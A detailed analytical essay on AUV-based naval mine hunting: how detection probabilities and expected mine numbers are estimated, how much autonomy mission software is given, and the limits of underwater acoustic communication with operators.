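Using a single value of *p* for a whole box is a simplification. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting* (Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors, 2021) maps the estimated probability of detecting and classifying a mine in each 2-by-2-metre square of a bay off the Italian island of Elba, using sonar data a HUGIN AUV recorded in 2013. The probability was generally high over smooth sediment in the deeper half of the bay, lower and patchy over seagrass, and low in the surf zone. False alarms increased where the seabed had a lot of fine texture.

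NATO's traditional measure, percentage clearance, averages all of this into one figure, and Hammond and colleagues object that it can hide a lot of local variation. Suppose that, in the example box, three quarters of the seabed is smooth, with *p* = 0.9, and a quarter is seagrass, with *p* = 0.5. The average is still 0.8, and two independent looks everywhere give an official clearance level of 93 per cent for the whole area. A ship that keeps to the smooth part faces a risk of about 0.25 per cent, but one that crosses seagrass the whole way faces about 6 per cent.

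The remedy may take little effort in such a case, because the commander can move the route instead of extending the search. The commander can do this only if someone passes on the map as well as the average.

Navies can also misjudge *p* by relying on experience in their own waters. Much of the seabed off eastern Australia is smooth and firm, which makes mines easy to distinguish. According to the Royal Australian Navy's *Mine Counter Measures off the Australian Theatre*, constant work in such ideal conditions can create a false sense of certainty. But the US National Academies note that a few mines can make a highly effective minefield where the bottom is rough and littered with mine-like objects.

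### Tools that estimate search performance

Before a dive, planners can get *p* from software that models the sonar. ESPRESSO, a NATO program, plots detection probability against distance to the side of the vehicle. In their trials, Yordanova and Gips estimated MUSCLE's curve from sonar data. It peaked at about 70 metres and fell at shorter and longer distances.

They counted sonar data as "good" wherever the estimated detection probability was above 0.05, a threshold they called arbitrary. The choice hardly mattered for comparing lane layouts, which was their purpose. But if a planning tool used the same threshold to colour a coverage map, it would mark some seabed as covered even though the recognition software would miss about 19 out of 20 mines there. An operator may never see the setting that determines what counts as a "look".

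Newer tools estimate performance from the vehicle's own recordings during or after a dive, an approach called through-the-sensor evaluation. Software measures image properties in each small patch and converts them into a detection probability, using a relationship learned from real or simulated sonar data. Sæbø describes a Norwegian tool of this kind, MCM Insite, which takes the sharpness, noise and texture of the images and looks up the expected performance in tables. It also has an entry for the "fraction undetectable", presumably the share of mines that no sonar look would reveal. The Norwegian researchers tested the tool on board an AUV during a 2018 mission. *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018) likewise uses seabed complexity recorded by a HUGIN vehicle to predict where detection will be poor.

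This improves on a single guess made in harbour because it would catch bad sonar conditions that a fixed plan cannot anticipate. It still relies on human judgement, because MCM Insite's tables depend on the type of mine that people expect and on how they will analyse the data. If they choose a table for large cylinders and the enemy has laid small, oddly shaped mines, the map will be wrong, however detailed it is.

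The learned relationship can also be inaccurate. In one of Yordanova and Gips's trials, the estimated chance of missing a target was fairly high even though the seabed was flat and uniform. They thought a poorly trained model was the likely cause. An estimate that is too high errs on the safe side, but a poorly trained model could as easily produce one that is too low.

Hammond and colleagues tested their own method on 40 simulated minefields with about 15 mines each, and it gave the best estimate of the original number of mines in 27 of them. The method uses a small probability model for each patch of seabed, which combines the sonar contact, the identification and the result of the crew's attempt to destroy the object. In a typical case, a sonar contact raises the probability of a mine in that patch from 0.003 per cent to 21 per cent, and identification as a mine raises it to 93 per cent.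 If the crew then set off a charge and see a mine-sized explosion, the probability that the patch held a mine rises above 99.9 per cent. If they watch for an explosion of that size and see none, it drops to about 60 per cent.

In that comparison, the method used the exact detection probability *p* for every patch, since the simulation had generated it. The test is good evidence that explosions are worth recording, but it cannot show how accurate the estimates are when *p* is wrong, which is the more worrying case at sea.

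### Who chooses the number of mines

Someone has to estimate the other input, λ, from intelligence about the enemy's mine stocks, its minelaying vessels and what those vessels were seen doing, because the sonar does not provide it.

Some traditional models avoid the question by treating every possible number of mines as equally likely. Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy warfare centre, argues in *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity* that this is absurd, and calculates that it is practically the same as expecting a quadrillion mines. That many mines would lie about 60 centimetres apart if spread over all the world's oceans.

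Rosenthal would rather ask the mine warfare staff whether there could be few mines or many, and how sure they are. Someone who saw a minelayer with room for ten mines can answer both questions fairly well. The answers set the mean and variance of a negative binomial distribution, which resembles the Poisson but allows for doubt about the mean.

That doubt matters because, with a Poisson distribution and a fixed λ, the number of mines the search finds has no effect on the estimate of how many it missed. The table below gives the average number of mines left after the search in 100-metre lanes, with *P* = 0.72, under three starting assumptions. The middle assumption is a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5.

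| Mines found | Poisson, mean fixed at 5 | Mean of 5, but very unsure | Any number equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

A crew that expected five mines but found twelve should no longer trust the estimate that 1.4 remain. The fixed Poisson model is useful for planning before the dive, but not for estimating how many mines remain afterwards.

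The table also shows that the traditional assumption distorts the results less than Rosenthal's quadrillion suggests. After a reasonably thorough search, this absurd prior gives answers close to those from the sensible one. Its answers are least accurate when little searching has been done. Before any search, it implies an unlimited number of mines, so a commander has no meaningful starting risk to compare with the risk afterwards.

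Hammond and colleagues instead limit the number of mines by assuming that a minelayer would not waste any by letting their blast circles overlap. With a blast radius of 60 metres, a field of 2 by 1 kilometres holds at most 128 mines. This upper limit is sensible against an efficient enemy, but less so against someone laying mines from a fishing boat at night.

*Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) notes that minehunters would rather overestimate the number of targets than underestimate it. This preference is understandable, but it lengthens the search. If the planner of the example box doubles λ from 5 to 10, the risk after the 37-hour search rises to just over 1 per cent, and a commander who had insisted on 1 per cent would have to order another pass.

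### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The conflict over the Strait of Hormuz shows how uncertain λ can be even in a closely watched waterway. Early on, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Iran had laid ten mines, and President Trump doubted even that, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran's Sea Mines Are One of Its Most Powerful Weapons*. Reuters' sources put the number at about a dozen, according to Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*. *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026) reported that by late June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, put the number in the strait's historic shipping lanes at about 80.

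In the example box, the same 37-hour search gives a risk of 1 per cent with a starting estimate of 10 mines and 8 per cent with a starting estimate of 80. Searching more lanes could lower both figures but could not establish which starting estimate was right.

The true number may also have been much lower than 80. Drawing on the Financial Times, Stephen (2026) wrote in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* in September that maritime authorities had reported no confirmed mine strikes. The article mentioned only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May, and satellite images showed no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims.

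Iran had reason to keep the number vague, since fear of mines can close a strait even when it contains few. Stickings and Watkins (2026) report in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* that in November the Revolutionary Guards were announcing ships hitting mines every day, claims that naval experts doubted. A planner who takes such claims at face value lets the enemy set λ. Retired Vice Admiral Kevin Donegan told Fox News Digital that a claim of mining has to be validated first, "and that takes time" (*U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*).

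### Who sets the accepted risk, and who sees it

In principle, a senior commander sets the accepted risk, and the mine hunters search until the remaining risk falls to that level. According to Rosenthal, if one pass does not achieve this, the staff plan and carry out another.

In practice, the deadline may determine how much risk is accepted. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners estimated that clearing the Khawr Abd Allah, the waterway leading to Iraq's port of Umm Qasr, would take about four weeks. They got 24 hours because a British ship had to bring in humanitarian supplies. Craig (2020), in *A new risk model for mine counter operations*, recalls that whatever the force could achieve in that time had to be defined as the acceptable risk. Sending the ship may well have been right, since people ashore needed the cargo, but the accepted risk no longer guided the search. A commander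 in that position would exercise more control by saying openly that the risk was high and that the cargo justified it.

The crews who run the risk usually have much less information about it than the commander does. Colin Barnard, a US Navy officer on NATO's maritime staff, explains in *The U.S. Navy Needs AWNIS for Mine Warfare* that NATO classifies the details of mine danger areas so that the enemy cannot learn which mines have been found. The warnings that merchant ships receive, he adds, can cover a wider area than the mines do. Kazianis (2026) points out in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* that when the US announced in August 2026 that it had cleared the two main routes through Hormuz, Admiral Brad Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed. A shipowner could not have worked out the risk from that announcement.

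Even a commander with access to everything may see only the final risk figure. The 0.5 per cent for the example box assumes five mines, none buried, and a detection probability of 0.8 in every look. With one mine, the figure would be 0.1 per cent; with ten, a fifth of them buried, it would be about 10 per cent. The lanes, sonar data and hours in the water would be the same in each case. Rosenthal suggests that software should compare the staff's starting estimate with what the search finds and warn the commander if they differ widely. This would catch a poor estimate of the number of mines if the search finds enough of them, but not a poor estimate of burial, because the search would not count the buried mines.

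## What the vehicle is allowed to decide during the mission

Before an AUV dives, its operators draw the lanes it will follow and a commander accepts a level of risk. They must also decide how far the vehicle's software may depart from the plan, because sonar conditions, contacts and faults become known only under water. An operator can restrict departures to emergencies or let the software add tasks that no person planned.

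### Fixed plans and emergency rules

In the simplest arrangement, the software follows a list of waypoints and leaves it only if something goes wrong. Richard Mills of Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that makes the HUGIN AUV, compared such a plan to a complex "if – then" decision tree, in which people have decided every action in advance, including when to abort. He said the vast majority of the company's defence customers used their vehicles this way.

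*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018) describes a typical deployment. The vehicle moves a safe distance from the ship and waits for the operator's permission to dive. It then holds at a set depth, calibrates its instruments and waits for an acoustic command to start the survey. If a sensor detects a leak, the software aborts the mission. In the open ocean, the vehicle then drops a weight and tries to surface. Without the weight, it should float up even if its motor has failed.

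A plan can also include an alternative survey that starts when a sensor gives a certain reading. For example, the operator could draw one set of lanes for a sonar range of 75 metres and another for 55, and let the software switch between them. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) describes a scale of autonomy for uncrewed aircraft that runs from 0 to 9. Switching between prepared plans is level 2, just above carrying out a single plan.

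This suits human control because someone can inspect every possible route before launch, but the number of routes grows quickly. Three sonar ranges, two lane directions and two heights above the seabed already give the operator 12 plans to check.

### Choosing among behaviours

Developers can avoid writing out every route by dividing the vehicle's work into behaviours, software modules that each steer it for one purpose. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a SeeByte control system with six behaviours: wait, transit, survey, hold position, transit along a replanned route, and avoid an obstacle.

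They interviewed one of the company's experts and drew a decision tree of how the software chooses. They then tracked whether a plan is ready, what the current objective is and whether it has changed, what kind of progress the vehicle is making, and whether it has found an obstacle. For instance, a vehicle heading to a survey area is in transit until an obstacle appears and the software switches to avoiding it.

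The five variables did not always predict the right behaviour, probably because the software also used some internal state that the researchers had not recorded. An operator who relied on the same short list would sometimes be surprised too. (Their field trial used surface vessels on a river in Boston, so it did not test the system under water.)

Behaviours can also call for different movements at the same moment, and designers have several ways to handle this. A behaviour tree checks conditions in a fixed order, so the designer can put the abort rule first. Neptune, SeeByte's mission software, lets only one behaviour control the vehicle at a time. The IvP Helm, an open-source program that Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) describe in *An Overview of MOOS-IvP and a Users Guide to the IvP Helm*, lets several behaviours influence the vehicle at once. It first sets a mode, which determines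 the behaviours that run, as Benjamin (2026) explains in course slides. Each running behaviour then scores the possible combinations of heading, speed and depth, and the helm selects the combination *x* with the highest weighted total,

*w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …,

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the first behaviour's score and *w*<sub>1</sub> its weight.

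Weighting allows smoother compromises, such as bending a lane slightly around a rock. But it is harder for an operator to predict, because a new weight can change the vehicle's movements in situations nobody considered. A fixed order is cruder but easier to check on paper.

Some designers are trying to keep the vehicle's choices readable as the software grows. *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* (Thierauf, 2025) describes new mission software for the research AUV Sentry that combines explicit symbolic rules with machine learning and fast reactions.

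### Goals instead of routes

With goal-based planning, the operator no longer draws the route. SeeByte's *Neptune Technical Whitepaper* (2018) describes a system in which the operator enters regions to survey and zones to avoid. The software checks which vehicles have the right equipment for each goal, builds a list of tasks, and can rehearse the mission before launch.

During the mission, Neptune can change that list. It may turn the lanes to suit the current. If the recognition software marks a mine-like object, Neptune creates a task to reinspect it and sends the task to the other vehicles by acoustic message. A vehicle with suitable equipment then takes it on. According to SeeByte's *Neptune*, a data sheet for the current version, vehicles can also swap tasks and work around malfunctions.

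Nobody approves each of these new tasks individually. Before launch, the operator approves the kind of task and the settings that trigger it. According to the white paper, operators can read and change the settings of every behaviour, but this check is optional. A crew in a hurry could therefore launch with a threshold that none of them has looked at.

### Adaptive missions at sea

The MANEX'13 trial, held off the Italian island of Elba between 30 September and 25 October 2013, was an early demonstration of replanning in mine hunting. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, took part with NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation. The aim was to search for mines and identify them in one dive.

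According to Sæbø, the vehicle searched the area with synthetic aperture sonar, and its computer turned the echoes into images during the dive. Recognition software then marked contacts in the images and scored them. The planning software used the contacts to work out a new route, and the vehicle made a second pass to identify them with a camera. Mills describes a HUGIN demonstration with the same sequence, in which the vehicle photographed the highest-priority contacts without operator input.

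The scores can determine which contacts the vehicle photographs. In Sæbø's examples, the software gave a cylinder 99 per cent and a Rockan, a wedge-shaped Swedish mine, 81 per cent. It gave one image of a Manta, a squat Italian mine, 99 per cent and another 63 per cent. If an operator had set the threshold for a second pass at 70 per cent, the vehicle would have photographed the first Manta but not the second.

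The second pass also depends on accurate navigation. A camera has a range of only a few metres under water, so if the position estimate has drifted by 10 metres since the first pass, the vehicle may photograph empty sand. HUGIN can reduce the drift by matching the seabed beneath it to a map it made during the search.

In September 2022, the NATO centre split the work between two AUVs off Portugal. Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues (2023) describe this work in *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*. MUSCLE surveyed the seabed and reported possible mines to a command system on the surface. A smaller vehicle, BIONDo, then inspected contacts with an acoustic camera that has a maximum range of 15 metres. The messages between them work whether a central planner assigns the tasks or the vehicles take them on themselves. Using a central planner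 leaves an obvious place for a person to intervene.

The vehicle can re-inspect only objects that the software has already marked. At the 2022 trials, the centre's older detector found 28 per cent of the targets. A newer one found 56 per cent, but only in later processing, because MUSCLE's computer could not run it in real time alongside the sonar processing. A camera pass over every contact would have helped to rule out rocks, but it would not have found the mines that the detector missed.

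A US Navy laboratory in Florida has tested a single vehicle that can interrupt its own search. *Advanced Autonomy for UUV-Based Synthetic Aperture Sonar* (Todd, Rodriguez-Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which "monitors" watch for events the current task does not cover, such as a sensor fault or a new object, and "solvers" change the plan in response. In one run, the vehicle began a survey with 600-metre lanes spaced 60 metres apart. It detected a long, thin object on the seabed and left the lanes to follow it. When the software marked a small object nearby, the vehicle stopped following the long one, made a more detailed sonar image of the small one and headed for its exit point.

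The run achieved what the team wanted, but the vehicle did not finish the planned survey. With other settings, it could have gone back to following the long object, finished mapping it and then searched for more. In a mine search, this choice of settings would be one of the most important in the plan, because it determines whether a single interesting contact can leave the rest of the box unsearched.

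### Systems in service in 2025 and 2026

Navies now own vehicles with these functions. Kongsberg's *Safer, faster, and more effective mine countermeasures operations* says several NATO navies use HUGIN for mine hunting, and lists identification during the mission and an on-board target list among the vehicle's capabilities. The company also advertises goal-based planning for HUGIN in *Proven performance and trusted autonomy in underwater operations*. According to Sæbø, Norway bought four HUGINs with cameras and on-board recognition for a new mine-hunting force due to be fully operational in 2028.

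Neptune has had more multinational use. SeeByte's *MCM Toolbox* reports that American, British and Dutch units ran a joint search at a NATO exercise in 2023, using one MK18 Mod 2 and two REMUS 100 vehicles. The vehicles re-inspected contacts that the recognition software had marked during the search. SeeByte calls this the first such mission by operational units from several nations. It also reports that Royal Navy teams used Neptune for missions with the American and Dutch navies at the 2025 exercise.

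These accounts come from the manufacturers, and they are a better guide to what the vehicles can do than to what crews allow them to do on a real operation. Some crews keep a person more closely involved in identification. The Australian Department of Defence reported in *Sea floor missions build understanding* (2026) that Australian and American personnel at an exercise off Hawaii that year paired a HUGIN Superior with a remotely operated vehicle to locate, identify and investigate objects on the seabed.

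### Quality, coverage or duration

Atyabi and colleagues report that experts have named uncertainty about how a vehicle will respond as one reason for not adopting adaptive planning. *Adaptive Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, a study of oceanographic missions, also identifies a gap in the analysis of these vehicles' risks. Part of the uncertainty is unavoidable. In *AUV* (2019), a talk to the subsea industry, Sæbø explained that a fixed plan has a known duration and coverage but an unknown quality. If the vehicle adapts to protect quality, either the coverage or the duration becomes unknown.

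Suppose again that the operator planned paired lanes in the 2 by 5 kilometre box for a sonar range of 75 metres, but the sonar reaches only 55. An adaptive vehicle would have to place its lanes closer together, so that each pair covers a strip 155 metres wide, and would need 13 pairs instead of 10 to cover the box. The figures below assume that the software corrects the spacing from the start.

| Plan | Hours without turns | Seabed seen | Unseen seabed |
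|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lanes | 18.5 | 70% | Strips throughout the box |
| Adaptive, must cover the box | 24 | 100% | None |
| Adaptive, must return on time | 18.5 | 77.5% | One block at the end |

Even the adaptive vehicle that returns on time does better than the fixed plan here, because it surveys more of the seabed and the part it misses is a single block that a later dive can search. The vehicle that must cover the whole box does best, but it returns more than five hours late.

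Second passes make the duration still harder to predict. At ten minutes each, 30 camera inspections add five hours, and nobody knows before the dive whether the software will mark 5 contacts or 50. An operator can cap the number of inspections or have the vehicle finish its lanes first.

Crews have to plan around this. Sæbø mentioned ship and crew time, the weather and coordination with other systems as factors. A crew that expects to recover its AUV at dawn may have to wait half a day in an area it would prefer to leave.

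The uncertainty can be small if the operator limits what the software may change. In Yordanova and Gips's trial with an overestimated sonar range, the software could adjust only the lane spacing. It corrected the range after the first pair of lanes and added one lane, which made the route 14 per cent longer.

Software can also respond to the seabed. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (2024) presents two ways to measure terrain complexity on board and uses them for "mission repair", which means changing the plan during the dive when conditions threaten the mission's purpose. One measure is based on how well the recognition software performs. The other builds in expert judgement, and its complexity maps matched what experienced users expected. This helps prior control, because an operator who can guess which patches the software will rate as difficult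 can better foresee where it will change the plan.

The operator still has to decide what a repair may do. Yordanova and Gips note that clutter sometimes calls for a second look from another angle and sometimes makes an area impossible to hunt. The vehicle should spend more time in areas that need a second look and leave those it cannot hunt. A vehicle that abandons difficult patches will finish with better average image quality, but it may have skipped the best places to hide mines. *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* explores a more radical change, in which the vehicle maps seabed complexity on board to assess sooner whether ships could pass through the area. This suits a commander who needs one safe route more than a fully cleared area.

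### Limits the operator can write in

The operator can set limits on whatever freedom the software has. Each limit needs a value and a response for when the vehicle reaches it, and the response can matter as much as the value.

MIT's *The OpRegionV24 Behavior*, for example, describes two older modules for keeping a vehicle inside its operating region. One stopped the vehicle if it crossed a limit but did nothing to prevent the crossing, and the other steered it back. The newer module combines the two. Stopping is reasonable for a boat, but an AUV that stops its motor may drift with the current or float to the surface.

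The software also checks boundaries against the vehicle's estimated position. If that estimate could be wrong by 40 metres, a boundary 20 metres from another vehicle's working area does not guarantee that the two vehicles stay apart. As a second safeguard, Neptune assigns vehicles different depths when they move between areas.

A minimum height above the seabed protects the vehicle from rocks, while time and battery limits should bring it back. Setting these limits takes more thought than choosing a round number. On a vehicle with 8 hours' endurance, a 10 per cent battery reserve lasts 48 minutes. A 4-kilometre trip back at 1.5 metres per second takes 44 minutes in still water but 67 minutes against a current of half a metre per second, so a reserve that is enough on one tide can be too small when the current changes.

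Operators can also leave out behaviours they do not want, such as re-inspection. Some behaviours depend on other software. In Neptune, a rule that sends an unhealthy vehicle back to base works only if a battery monitor is running. The planning software can check this before launch.

Surfacing needs its own conditions. In a teaching example from MIT (2024), the vehicle surfaces after 200 seconds at depth, waits up to 600 seconds for a satellite fix, and then dives again. The rule is sensible, but with those values the vehicle would interrupt each 5-kilometre lane in the example box 16 times. If jamming blocked the satellite signal, the vehicle would spend the full 600 seconds on the surface each time and dive without a fix.

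### When two sensible rules conflict

Suppose an AUV is searching a bay 10 metres deep. One rule keeps it at least 5 metres above whatever is beneath it, so that it does not hit anything. Another keeps it at least 5 metres below the surface, so that boats do not hit it. Over a flat seabed, the vehicle can satisfy both by staying exactly 5 metres down.

Then it reaches a rock 2 metres high. To clear the rock by 5 metres, it must rise to a depth of 3 metres, which breaks the surface rule. If it stays at 5 metres, it breaks the seabed rule. Software that checks rules in a fixed order will obey whichever comes first. Software that weighs them may do something odder. If each rule's penalty grows with the square of the violation and both have the same weight, the best depth *z* is the one that minimises

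(*z* − 3)<sup>2</sup> + (5 − *z*)<sup>2</sup>,

which is 4 metres. The vehicle then breaks both rules by a metre. Tripling the weight of the surface rule moves it to 4.5 metres, where it still breaks both.

The software could steer around the rock instead, but that would leave a gap in the sonar coverage. It could also abort, but the vehicle would then surface among the boats that the second rule was meant to keep it away from.

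An operator could have spotted this conflict before launch, because the two limits add up to the full depth of the water. If the tide fell by a metre, the vehicle could not obey both rules anywhere in the bay. A rehearsal that used the chart depth but ignored the tide would have missed the problem. Reducing the surface limit to 2 metres when no boats are expected would solve it, and so would ranking the rules and accepting the consequences.

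Conflicts over emergencies are harder to settle in advance. A leaking vehicle should surface so that its crew can recover it, but in hostile water it should stay hidden. Capture is a realistic concern, since Iran claimed in September 2026 to have seized an American REMUS 600 in the Strait of Hormuz (Stephen N R, *Iran claims US underwater drone seizure*, 2026). The operator could tell the vehicle to head for a safer recovery point before it surfaces. That may save a vehicle with a slow leak, but one with a fast leak may sink on the way with all its sonar data, and another vehicle would then have to search the same lanes again.

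## Communicating with a submerged vehicle and stopping it

Pre-set limits and emergency rules have to cover most of a dive, because an operator can override them only if a message reaches the vehicle. Radio, which controls most other drones, barely works in the sea. Salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves, so a signal at 1 megahertz loses nearly two thirds of its amplitude every 25 centimetres. Wi-Fi and satellite signals fade even faster because they use higher frequencies.

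Sound travels for kilometres under water, so most AUVs carry an acoustic modem, which turns data into sound and back. Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues call sound the only way to communicate under water beyond a couple of hundred metres (*Adaptable Underwater Networks*, 2020). But sound travels 200,000 times slower than radio, and the usable band is typically only a few kilohertz wide, so it carries very little data.

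### Delays and data rates

Suppose a ship is 5 kilometres from its AUV. A signal takes 3.3 seconds to arrive, so an exchange takes about 6.7 seconds even if the vehicle answers instantly. At 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves 10 metres in that time. With that delay, an operator can change the vehicle's plan but cannot steer it around a rock.

The data rate is usually the tighter limit. A sonar image of 100 by 100 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 80,000 bits. If each pixel covers 3 centimetres, the image shows a patch of seabed 3 metres square, about enough for one contact and its shadow. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2026) describes a modem, tested in lakes and coastal waters, that sends 1,000 bits per second over a stable range of up to 5,500 metres. It would need 80 seconds to send the image's data, plus 15 seconds for the 0.3-second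 preambles before each of the 50 packets. In those 95 seconds or so, the vehicle would travel more than 140 metres.

| Link | Range | Data rate | Time for the image, without preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic, NATO's JANUS standard | Depends on the modem | 80 bit/s | 17 minutes |
| Acoustic, the lake and coastal modem | 5,500 m | 1 kbit/s | 80 seconds |
| Acoustic, a commercial modem from a 2018 trial | Up to 3,500 m | Up to 13.9 kbit/s | 6 seconds |
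| Optical, off the shelf | Tens of metres | About 10 Mbit/s | 0.008 seconds |

None of these links can carry a full sonar record fast enough to be useful. Sending a terabyte, roughly what the Franco-British towed sonar transmits in a day, would take about 250 years at 1 kbit/s and nine days over the optical link. Murky water, stray light and poor alignment also weaken optical links.

Another vehicle can carry the data instead. Hamilton and colleagues call this a "data mule", and give its delivery time as

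*T* = *T*<sub>hail</sub> + *T*<sub>outward trip</sub> + *T*<sub>upload</sub> + *T*<sub>return trip</sub> + *T*<sub>download</sub>.

The two 5-kilometre trips alone take 111 minutes at 1.5 metres per second. If the mule carries a gigabyte and transfers it at 10 Mbit/s at each end, the effective rate is nearly 1 Mbit/s. If it carries only the 80,000-bit image, the rate is 12 bits per second, which is slower than JANUS. A mule is therefore useful for bulk data that can wait more than two hours.

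The AUV can also surface and use Wi-Fi or a satellite link. This gives the operator far more capacity, but it interrupts the search.

### NATO's common signal

Underwater modems from different manufacturers often use incompatible signals. NATO recognised JANUS as a common digital format in March 2017 and lists mine detection among its possible uses. NATO's earlier underwater standards covered analogue voice, Morse and distress signals, according to the NATO Standardization Office's *Digital underwater signalling standard for network node discovery and interoperability* (2017).

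A basic JANUS packet carries 64 bits. Error-correction coding turns them into 144 short tones, and another 32 tones go in front so that the receiver can find the start. Each tone lasts 6.26 milliseconds, so the packet takes about 1.1 seconds to send. The modem hops among 13 pairs of frequencies and plays one tone from a pair for each coded bit (Li and Zheng, *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands*). An echo of the previous tone usually arrives at a frequency the receiver is no longer checking. This makes the signal slow but robust in shallow water, where sound bounces off the surface and the seabed.

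*Comparative Analysis of Throughput Maximization Strategies in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Cosimo, Montanari and colleagues, 2024) compared JANUS with a faster kind of signal in the Venetian Lagoon and at La Spezia. JANUS generally delivered a larger share of its packets, but in the lagoon the faster signal delivered more data per second at distances up to 600 metres. JANUS used 3 to 30 times as much energy per bit sent, though the gap was smaller per bit received. At La Spezia, a nearby yacht's echo sounder probably interfered with the tests, and the fastest setting delivered no packets.

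For an abort command, JANUS's reliability matters more than speed. But *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) notes that the standard does not define a full set of networking rules. Mahieu, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Acknowledgement strategies for the JANUS medium access control protocol* that it does not specify acknowledgements or retransmissions. An operator who uses JANUS alone to send a command therefore does not learn whether it arrived. Mahieu and colleagues propose adding both functions, but have tested them only in simulations where packet collisions were the sole cause of loss.

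Li and Zheng also tested faster versions in lakes and at a coastal site. These versions sent the basic packet at up to 730 bit/s and the data after it at up to 34.5 kbit/s. They used frequencies around 115 kHz, about ten times higher than the original band, and sound at such frequencies fades over a much shorter distance.

### How many messages arrive

*Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Cosimo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether two AUVs could improve their communication link by changing depth. The vehicles exchanged messages off La Spezia on 19 November 2025, in water about 108 metres deep. One vehicle measured the speed of sound as it descended and chose the depth where sound travelled slowest, since sound tends to stay near such a layer. The other vehicle sent 100 packets before the depth change and 100 after it.

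| Initial distance | Packets received before | Packets received after |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 98 | 59 |
| 265 m | 78 | 35 |
| 960 m | 9 | 15 |
| 1,030 m | 15 | 17 |

The paper reports an improvement at about 1 kilometre and negligible differences at shorter distances, but its table doesn't support this very well. Reception fell by about 40 packets in both short-range runs, and the gains at 1 kilometre were small enough to be chance. The vehicles also drifted by an unknown amount, and the signal was strongest when they were stern to stern and weakest when they were bow to bow. The trial shows that the link can be unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of how to improve it.

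Messages in the 960-metre run took about 1.5 seconds to arrive, although sound covers that distance in 0.64 seconds. Sending and processing the packet presumably took most of the remaining time, so an estimate of the delay based only on distance would be too low.

*System Architecture and Communication Infrastructure for the RoboVaaS project* (2022) reports that 66 per cent of packets sent between stationary modems 300 to 375 metres apart arrived, and that range was shorter when one modem was moving. In Hamilton and colleagues' simulations of a North Sea site, warm surface water in July bent sound towards the seabed and limited the range to between 1 and 1.8 kilometres. The same modem usually had a longer range in January.

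A crew therefore cannot rely on the range printed on a modem's data sheet. Li, Chitre and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* that underwater acoustics, unlike radio, has no widely accepted standard channel models. Their library lets engineers test equipment against channels recorded at sea, which should at least expose designs that work only in favourable conditions.

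### Relays through surface craft

A relay on the surface can receive the AUV's messages through an acoustic modem and pass them on by radio. In the 2 by 5 kilometre search box, a relay at the centre is never more than 2.7 kilometres from the vehicle. A modem with a range of 3.5 kilometres would cover the whole box, but one with the July ranges from the North Sea simulation would cover only 31 to 68 per cent of it.

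Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte tried such a relay in a Scottish sea loch (Robb, Scharff Willners et al., 2018, *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*). The operator was in a control room on shore, without direct access to an acoustic modem. A small uncrewed surface craft called Sonobot passed messages between the room's Wi-Fi and an AUV on a short survey. The operator could start the mission, watch its progress on a map and ask a chat program about it.

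The chat program, MIRIAM, could answer questions and explain some of the vehicle's behaviour, but it could not send commands. Operators used SeeByte's ordinary mission software to start the mission or abort to a recovery point. This was sensible for a prototype, since misunderstanding a command is more dangerous than misunderstanding a question.

The trial also showed that MIRIAM could not properly handle an AUV that dropped in and out of contact, because the developers had built it with a simulator in which every vehicle was always available on Wi-Fi. An interface that works well in a classroom may fail at sea when contact is intermittent.

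Vehicles can also restore a link themselves by moving. Cosimo, Costa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in Norwegian waters, UAN11, in which AUVs detected that they had lost contact and repositioned. During a mine search, however, a vehicle that leaves its lane to find a better signal may create a gap in the sonar coverage.

### What an operator can see and change

A short status message can contain the vehicle's position, depth, battery level, current task and any fault. A contact report can add the location of a mine-like object and the recognition software's score. These messages are small enough to send over a slow link, and they let an operator notice when a vehicle is behind schedule or low on power.

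Sending images is harder but possible. If the software marks 50 contacts, sending a small image of each takes 67 minutes at 1 kbit/s, a small part of an 18.5-hour search. An operator could then reject the obvious rocks before the vehicle spends ten minutes inspecting each one. The vehicle would have to leave its second passes until later or wait for the operator's answer. If it turns back as soon as the software marks a contact, the image arrives too late for the operator to affect the decision to inspect.

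Even with a perfect link for these images, the operator would see only what the software had marked, and could not check the full record for missed mines, blurred strips or poor range in time to repeat a lane. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same choice in their mine-hunting scenario, where sending all the data overloads the link and processing it on board means accepting the recognition software's errors.

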